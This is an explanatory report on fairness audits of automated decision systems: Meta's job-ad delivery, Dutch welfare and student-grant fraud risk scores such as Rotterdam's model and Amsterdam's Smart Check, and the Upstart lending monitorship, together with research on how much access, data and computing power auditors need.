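European complaints about Facebook's job ads also began with outsiders buying ads. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, advertised real vacancies there without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the ad for psychologists. The group found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

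Unlike the comparison of Domino's and Instacart, this test did not control for qualifications, and more men than women are trained mechanics. But under Europe's burden-of-proof rules, such evidence can be enough to require the company to disprove discrimination. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex, according to the legal journal MediaLaws. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, report that Meta failed to refute the presumption of discrimination. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

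In October 2025 the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination by sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Défenseur recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it would do. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was assessing its options, according to a fuller version of the story on LexisNexis.

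In the Dutch case, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the hearing in October 2026 in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. She said Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its system uses sex, age, location and interests to decide who sees an ad. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. The complainants suspect that ethnic origin affects delivery too, but their tests could measure only sex and age. It is unclear what, if anything, Meta has changed in Europe since the two decisions.

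## Fraud scoring of welfare and student grants in the Netherlands

Some Dutch public authorities have handed over their software or helped outsiders to test it, whereas researchers had to buy ads to find out how Meta's software treated people. The Dutch authorities use risk scores to decide which people on benefits or grants to investigate for fraud. A national scandal and a court ruling had made it hard for them to defend keeping such scores secret.

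In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the use of income and Dutch nationality as inputs to the algorithm. But officials also picked parents for investigation in other ways, and it remains unclear how large a role the algorithm played, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*.

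SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined up to 17 categories of personal data from tax, welfare and other authorities to flag people for possible fraud. Six organisations, including a trade union and a group of human rights lawyers, sued the state, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the state kept the risk model secret even from the judges, who found the law too opaque to justify the intrusion. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, but it could not test whether this happened. The ruling applied only to SyRI, so other fraud scores stayed in use.

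### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to produce documents, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The model was trained on the results of past investigations, and its label for rule-breaking covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

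Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked governments across Europe for the materials behind models like this. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam provided the model itself, along with the code and a list of the 315 inputs. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. But it accidentally left the real records, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts. The reporters used them for their analysis and planned to delete them after publication. The process took nearly two years. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that American agencies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets.

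The reporters tested each input in two ways. They compared the actual scores of people with and without a trait, which showed whom the model flagged. They also copied the records and changed only that trait, for example by making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. This paired test on the whole dataset showed whether the trait itself raised the score. In both tests, they treated the top tenth of scores as high risk.

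The model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men, and changing only a person's sex to female also raised the score. The people in the records were about 2.2 times as likely to have a high-risk score with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Parents and people with money problems also scored higher. When the reporters gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

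Age had the strongest effect, with younger people scoring higher. Their scores were based on very little evidence, because the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

Lighthouse Reports did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so it could not calculate false positive rates or precision. Some of the score differences may reflect real differences in how often people broke the rules. But the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding violations than choosing people at random, which is a weak justification for the gaps. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had also concluded that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin.

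Rotterdam paused the model in mid-2021, after the city's own checks found bias that it could not remove. The model had been out of use for almost two years by the time of the 2023 investigation, though the Pulitzer Center credits that investigation with forcing the city to stop. The code included a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

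### Student grants and three neutral criteria

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is currently €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. From 2012 to 2023, the grants agency, DUO, used a risk score to look for students who claimed the larger grant while secretly living at home. Unlike Rotterdam's system, the score used fixed rules rather than a model trained on data. It gave more points to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. DUO's staff then chose students from the resulting list for home visits by outside inspectors. Students who failed the check had to repay money and could also be fined.

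Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that the developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and that DUO did not properly investigate warnings from its own employees and from lawyers. In June 2023, three Dutch news organisations published a survey of lawyers who had defended students against DUO. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), 367 of the 376 students in their cases, or 98%, had a migration background. Students who go to court are not a random sample of those DUO checked, and fewer than half of the lawyers replied. Still, the figure led the education minister to halt the selection process and commission an investigation.

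DUO had no data on students' ethnicity, so the first investigators, from the accountancy firm PwC, looked at neighbourhoods. They found that DUO had probably checked students from areas with many migrant residents more often than the risk score alone would explain. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied data on students' countries of birth and origin as group totals. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten.

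An auditor could test the score using only totals, without knowing any individual's origin, because all students with the same type of education, age band and distance from their parents got the same number of points. Suppose 1,000 students have a high-risk combination, and 400 of them have a non-European background. Another 3,000 have low-risk combinations, and 300 of them have a non-European background. The score would then flag 400 of the 700 students with a non-European background, or 57%, and 600 of the 3,300 others, or 18%.

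Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used the data for a second report in May 2024, which found that the score rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Minister of Education, Culture and Science, reports that in the next step, when staff manually selected students for home visits, they chose students with a non-European background six times as often as students of Dutch origin. The investigators found no sign that individual officials did this deliberately. Some of the gap may have come from DUO's instructions, which excluded student housing from visits.

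A gap of this kind can be lawful in Europe if the criteria that disadvantage one group are appropriate and necessary. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, so the auditors could test whether its criteria predicted misuse. Age and type of education did not predict it well enough to justify their use. Distance from parents predicted misuse to some extent, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

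*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tested whether auditors could have found the problem without any data on origin. A program sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters according to the three criteria, to find any with unusually high or low rates of high-risk scores. The score had rated 50% of students in the worst-affected cluster as high risk, compared with 3% in the least affected. Using the official totals, the researchers estimated that about 41% of students in the worst-affected cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the least affected, so the clusters did indicate which group was disadvantaged.

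### Repaying the students

In October 2024, a Dutch court threw out DUO's case against one student because the agency had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection. Two weeks later, the minister promised to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the selection since 2012, for about 10,000 students. The ministry expected this to cost €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. A few dozen students received early payments in 2025, according to Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025), and the main repayment programme began that September.

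In April 2026, the state accepted liability for further harm (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). It will offer €2,000 plus interest to each student who had to pay, and €500 to each of about 12,000 others who had a home visit but no penalty. Students who had to pay can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did break the rules, because the state can no longer rely on the evidence against them.

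### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, aware that earlier systems had gone badly. Under the existing process, a caseworker read each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes. Payments could be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening instead of caseworkers, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

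The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

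Neither precaution addressed possible bias in the labels. The model learned which applications earlier staff had considered worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. The training data also differed from the applications the model would screen. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

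The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. The city responded by using fewer inputs and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

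### Which mistakes to equalise

As the COMPAS dispute showed, a model usually cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once when base rates differ between groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the original version of Smart Check. The last row shows the measure the city chose.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
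|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Measured by precision, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. Dutch applicants fared better on the other three measures. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. City officials thought precision was a better measure of efficiency than of harm to vulnerable groups.

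A city can calculate the chosen measure, the share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged, by investigating only the people the model flags. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong. But the chosen measure can make a gap look smaller. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely than Dutch applicants to be flagged, yet the share of all applicants wrongly flagged was only 29% higher for the non-Dutch group. This is because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing wrong with their applications.

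### The first bias test and the caseworkers' results

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

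Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and seemed more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that the existing process was neutral. The comparison also showed that the model would subject different people to needless investigations, and that it was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were.

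### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83 brings both totals to 50. The developers would then count the remaining Western cases less and the remaining non-Western cases more. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to treat inputs correlated with nationality as signs of a problem.

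This worked on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

But the correction widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between full-time parents and other people, with parents more likely to be wrongly flagged. The chosen measure did not show either change. The developers had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it remained. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned in a letter that equal results by migration background could still hide discrimination against groups such as migrant women.

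### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the model on real applications. The city's public notice said the pilot ran from April to July 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers had also wrongly flagged both groups more often. The reporters also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, a comparison the city had not made.

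The model also increased the number of investigations, which the city had built it to reduce, and its flags were about as likely to lead to a real problem as the caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low, because the share of investigation-worthy cases was far higher in the training data than among new applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the bias, which is harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern in the old investigations that was weaker among the new applicants, but nobody has shown this.

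The result for women is less certain than it sounds. Lighthouse reports the 22% difference without a margin of error, which would depend on how many people of each sex the model wrongly flagged. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. The significance test that researchers used on Facebook's job ads would give a Z of 1.4, so chance could easily produce the difference. If the shares were 24.4% and 20%, also a 22% difference, Z would be 2.1 and the result would be just significant. The pilot is good evidence that success on old data did not guarantee fairness for new applicants, but weaker evidence that the model would have kept disadvantaging women.

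It is also unclear how directly the pilot compared the model with people. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse reports that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison relies on the caseworkers' earlier record with different applicants.

In late November 2023, after the summer's testing, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. Some of the team had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

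### Running an auditor's code inside the city

Lighthouse could check these results through an unusual arrangement with Amsterdam. The city had released the model and its documentation soon after a request in January 2023, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters therefore wrote their own tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals, such as the number of women the model had wrongly flagged. The totals covered the training data, the first bias test and the pilot, broken down by sex, age, nationality and parenthood.

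This let the reporters choose their own questions, giving them more freedom than Guidehouse had when it reviewed Meta's ad delivery. That is how they found the gap for parents. But each breakdown covered only one trait, so the reporters could not use it to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

The arrangement also required Lighthouse Reports to trust the city, which could have returned false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and its findings largely matched the city's internal reports. However, Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same. Other public bodies could use this method when privacy law prevents auditors from seeing records,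 but they would need to preserve the exact data and code behind each result.

### What the public register shows

Dutch authorities also describe their algorithms in a public online Algorithm Register. Amsterdam added Smart Check in spring 2023, before the pilot. The entry describes the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the role of staff. A welfare applicant could learn from it that the city was scoring applications, and a journalist could work out which documents to request.

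The entry is much less useful as a record of how the model performed. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page now marks Smart Check as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023. Yet after an update in September 2025, it still contained the claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff. Both claims predate the pilot, which contradicted them, and the entry does not mention the pilot's results.

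*Reexamining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam's Algorithm Register entry for its own model, says that the city uses the score only to invite people for an interview and that an employee decides whether they are entitled to benefits. It does not say who is invited most often. Amnesty International wants registration to be compulsory, and also wants authorities to publish anonymised data on fraud investigations, broken down by protected group. Those data would show much more about discrimination than a description of the software can.

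### Three lessons from Amsterdam

De Zwart believes cities should not score welfare applicants at all. He thinks it is wrong to judge people by predictions drawn from past behaviour, however carefully developers test the model. He suggests that Amsterdam use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The Participation Council also wanted the city to abandon Smart Check, and its argument about proportionality would apply even to a model with no gap between groups. But the council's 3% figure covers only fraud, while investigators also look for mistakes that could later leave people in debt.

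The Pulitzer Center places Amnesty with those who oppose any use of AI for such decisions, but Amnesty's own report is slightly less absolute. It calls on the Dutch government to stop all algorithmic risk profiling for welfare fraud, and to allow it again only where authorities can guarantee that it does not discriminate. The conditions include regular testing, independent oversight and a binding human rights impact assessment. Amnesty also thinks such a system may be impossible to build, so its position may come close to a ban in practice.

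Algorithm Audit is more permissive and accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions, provided that the system does not use protected traits such as sex. Smart Check did not use protected traits and still produced gaps between groups. The student grants case suggests a further condition, that each criterion be tested on a random sample before use to see whether it predicts fraud, a test that DUO's criteria for age and education would have failed.

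Others think Amsterdam gave up too soon. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that when the city stopped the pilot, it also chose to return to caseworkers, whose judgements had their own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the council had always said so, but she did not see this as a reason to add a discriminatory computer system.

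Berkers and Chen are right that scrapping a model does not make a process fair. But Smart Check had to do more than match the caseworkers' fairness to justify its cost and the extra investigations, and in the pilot it was no better than the caseworkers at finding problems. Another year of work might have improved it, but the city would have had to keep testing it on people who needed the money.

Random selection is an alternative to caseworkers and models. DUO has used it since 2023 to choose which students to check, exempting some vulnerable groups. It gives the remaining students the same chance of a check whatever their background, and it produces unbiased data on how often people break the rules. But it selects more people who have done nothing wrong than a good model would. By Rotterdam's own figures, its 315-input model found about three violations for every two that random selection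 would have found.

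## Lending models and how much access an auditor needs

Upstart, an American company, assesses applicants for personal loans on behalf of banks. Its model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early, which costs investors interest. It uses credit records along with less common information, such as where an applicant went to college. From 2020 to 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax examined the model for discrimination, with far more access than outside auditors usually get.

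### The agreement

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study accusing Upstart of charging people more if they had attended historically Black colleges or colleges with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings but changed how its model used education. It began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of entrants' average test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so its results don't show whether the changes helped.

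Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the Student Borrower Protection Center, Upstart hired Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor and paid it up to $1.75 million. The monitor's pay could not depend on its findings. Upstart had to provide the data and documents the monitor needed for its tests, but could withhold source code and technical details that the monitor did not reasonably need. All parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor decided the final text, except that no public report could give Upstart's specific results on any test. In return, the two groups agreed not to sue Upstart under fair-lending law while the agreement lasted.

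### The gaps

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record applicants' race, so the monitor used Upstart's own estimates of race, which were based on surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use.

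The monitor compared approval rates using the impact ratio, but with a threshold of 0.90 instead of the four-fifths rule's 0.80. It argued for a stricter threshold because a developer can change an automated model and measure the effect much more easily than an employer can with a hiring procedure. Black applicants were the only group whose approval rate was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, both in data from early 2021 and again a year later. Because of the ban on publishing specific results, the public cannot tell whether the ratio was 0.89 or far lower.

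Black, Hispanic and female applicants also got somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold for concern of 0.3 standard deviations. In their joint announcement, published by Upstart (2024), the parties made the stronger claim that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor had often seen such gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart may be right about the cause, but a gap with historical causes can still be larger than a lender's business requires.

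The monitor also checked whether any input was a close proxy, meaning one that helps the model only or mainly because it correlates with a protected trait. It found no good evidence of a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. The monitor checked inputs one at a time, so it could have missed proxies that the model creates by combining inputs.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

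A lender can predict repayment from many overlapping clues. One model might rely on how long ago an applicant opened their first credit account, and another on whether they pay their rent on time. The two models may make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. If members of group B tend to open credit accounts later in life, the first model will wrongly refuse more of them.

In the invented example below, each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 70 in group B would repay.

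| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 84 | 77 |
| Approved in group B | 60 | 67 |
| Wrongly refused in group A | 4 | 9 |
| Wrongly refused in group B | 14 | 9 |
| Approved, but would default | 12 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Both models are 85% accurate, and each approves 144 people, 12 of whom default. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the alternative and may never find it.

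The lender can raise the ratio only so far without making the model less accurate. A perfect model would approve 80 people in group A and 70 in group B, for a ratio of 0.875. To raise the ratio further, the lender would have to approve people who will default or refuse people who will repay.

### The search for an alternative

The monitor searched for alternatives on a replica of Upstart's model. It tried many subsets of the existing inputs and adjusted the settings that control training, retraining the model each time and measuring its accuracy and gaps. The plan was to retrain promising versions inside Upstart's own system to confirm the results.

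Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidate models, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares each with Upstart's existing model. It gives error in points on a scale that the public report does not define, to protect Upstart's commercial information.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
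| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's forecasts are exactly right, which the monitor knew was untrue. The data also left out refused applicants, some of whom would have repaid. Upstart itself would probably have earned more in fees under either alternative, because more people would have taken loans.

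Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did, which suggests that its extra error came mostly from predicting early repayment. This eased the worry that Model 2 would help Black applicants only by giving more people loans they couldn't repay. The monitor would probably have recommended it, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart look for alternatives with the same method at every update.

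### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The parties could not agree on when an alternative model is accurate enough. In a hypothetical example, the existing model's error on five sets of loans is 970, 985, 1,000, 1,015 and 1,030, and the alternative's error on the same sets is 974, 990, 1,006, 1,019 and 1,036. Upstart compares the two models set by set. The alternative is worse every time, by 5 points on average, so by Upstart's test it is clearly less accurate.

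The monitor started from the uncertainty in the existing model's performance. In this example, the model's average error is 1,000, with a standard error of about 11, so the average would often shift by that much on other loans. The alternative's average error of 1,005 is well within that range. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted any performance in the range by deploying its model, and could hardly call an alternative in the same range inadequate. For Upstart's real model, the range was 10 points either way, so Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not.

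To see whether small losses matter in practice, the monitor trained a simplified version of the model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period. On loans from early 2019, its error was 0.4 points worse overall, but it did better on two of five subsets. The monitor had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to choose which inputs to drop, which weakens the test.

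Upstart's comparison is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, but a reliably measured loss can still be too small to matter. The monitor's range is an odd way to judge whether a loss matters, because it shrinks as the number of test sets grows. The monitor calculated that using 15 test sets, Upstart's usual minimum, would narrow the range to about 5 points, which it considered too strict. Model 2 would then have passed by only 0.2 points, even though its value to the business would have been the same. A limit based on expected losses in money would be easier to justify, if the parties could agree on how to estimate them. Some lenders instead set a fixed limit, such as a 5% drop in a standard measure of accuracy.

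The law didn't settle how well an alternative had to perform. Under federal commentary on the lending rules, written before the government retreated from disparate impact, the test was whether an alternative could "reasonably" meet the business need as well as the original. Some courts have required alternatives to be "equally effective", and the monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart argued that its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions, since lenders and investors can take their money elsewhere.

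Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains why it matters whether a lender rejects every alternative model that is less accurate than its current one. Developers tune the current model to do as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse on it. A lender that accepts no drop can search diligently at every update and never adopt an alternative. The monitor warned that such testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

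### What the monitor could not compel

The agreement committed Upstart to adopting the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. If Upstart refused, the two groups could only end the agreement and regain their freedom to sue under fair-lending law. The parties could go to court to prevent a breach of confidentiality, but not to enforce any other part of the agreement, including the commitment to adopt recommendations.

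The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. By then Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tested every model update and looked for alternatives whenever an impact ratio fell below 0.90. But it planned to use its newest search method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing costs. It also proposed a programme offering lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two groups declined to help design or endorse it.

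### Estimating what a company could achieve

Someone who sues over a lending or hiring model rarely has as much access to it as a monitor does. The most direct way to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists is to build one, which may take more data and computing power than the plaintiff can afford. The company can also refuse to share its model and training data by calling them trade secrets.

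*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating whether an alternative exists without having to build one. For each gap between groups, there is a lowest error that models of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, can reach. Plotting these errors against the gaps gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the curve cannot narrow its gap without losing accuracy, but a model above it, such as the current model in the invented example, can.

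Tracing the frontier for a large model normally means training many large models. The researchers instead derived a formula, which they call a scaling law, for an upper bound on the frontier. It shows how the bound shifts with the size of the model and the amount of training data. An auditor trains as few as seven small models to estimate the formula's unknown values, then enters the disputed model's size and amount of training data to estimate the frontier for large models like it. If the disputed model's error is well above the frontier's estimated error at the same gap, the company could probably have found a less discriminatory alternative.

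The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the sizes of the model and the full training set. The company would have to provide most of this, but it could keep the model secret.

The formula depends on assumptions about how the data arise and about the models on the frontier. In simulations, it still described the frontier when those assumptions failed, but these were small experiments on artificial data, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a real lender. It also covers only one measure of accuracy and one measure of fairness, the difference in average predictions between groups. Even a perfect estimate of how much accuracy a lender loses by narrowing that gap would not have ended the dispute at Upstart, because it would not have shown how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

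### Access, queries and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. The researchers trained 1,650 small neural networks to make yes-or-no decisions about artificial people, each with five characteristics, including which of two groups they belonged to. A network's fairness gap was the difference between the two groups' shares of favourable decisions. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some networks for treating the groups differently and penalised others for doing so.

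The auditor in the experiment was another neural network, which the researchers call a probe. It saw a set of queries and the model's responses, and estimated the model's fairness gap. The researchers trained probes on 1,155 of the models, used 242 to choose settings, and tested the probes on the remaining 253. They varied three resources:

- Access began with only the yes-or-no decisions. The next level added the raw score behind each decision, and further levels added the values in the network's three internal layers, one at a time.
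- Data ranged from 4 to 100 queries per estimate, half of them from each group.
- Computing power, measured by the size of the probe, ranged from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable values.

They ran each combination 64 times and compared the best results. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each resource reduced the average error in the estimated gap.

| Resource increased | Reduction in average error |
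|---|---|
| Queries, with medium or large probes | 4 to 10 points |
| Computing power | 2 to 10 points |
| Access to the model's internals | 1 to 3 points |

Extra computing power helped most when the probe had many queries to learn from. With only 4 or 10 queries, full access reduced the error by just 1 or 2 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no decisions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

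A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's decisions, so the decisions already contain the information an auditor needs. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them. If an auditor simply counts approvals, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√[pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB]

where pA and pB are the groups' approval rates and nA and nB are the numbers of queries. With approval rates of 60% and 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for 50 queries per group and 1 point for 5,000. Seeing the model's internal layers does little to replace those queries.

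The experiment supports letting fairness auditors run many realistic queries before arguing over access to the model's internals. Some parts of an audit may still need deeper access. The experiment used tiny models, and "access" meant seeing their internal values, not the training data. Relman Colfax could have measured Upstart's approval gap from decisions and estimates of race, but it needed the inputs and the borrowers' repayment records to train alternative models. A company can also misreport its model's responses, and Goyal and colleagues found that detecting this depends much more on access to the model's internals.

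### Why companies refuse access, and possible compromises

Companies object that outside access can expose trade secrets and personal information. Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone who sends enough queries may be able to infer how a model works, recover parts of its training data or train a copy. These risks grow with the number of queries, and queries are what fairness audits need most. A company can reduce the risks by contracting with a known auditor instead of opening the model to everyone.

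Goyal and colleagues suggest that a lender that will not reveal its model's internals could instead allow more queries and pay for more computing power. The auditor would lose little by this trade when measuring a fairness gap. Cen and colleagues' method allows a similar trade when the auditor is looking for alternatives, with the lender providing a sample of the training data instead of the model.

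A contract can protect a company that grants an auditor deeper access. Under the Upstart agreement, the monitor could not disclose confidential data or trade in Upstart's shares, and it gave full reports only to the parties. But these safeguards made testing much slower and more laborious than similar work inside a company or by a regulator. A company can also run an auditor's code on its own computers, as the city of Amsterdam did, if the auditor is willing to trust the results the company sends back.

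A company can protect its model and still disclose how the model's decisions affect people. A competitor could learn almost nothing from an impact ratio about how Upstart predicts defaults, yet the agreement kept the ratio secret. Readers of the public reports therefore know that Black applicants were approved less often, but not by how much, and they cannot check the monitor's judgement that Model 2 was a worthwhile improvement.

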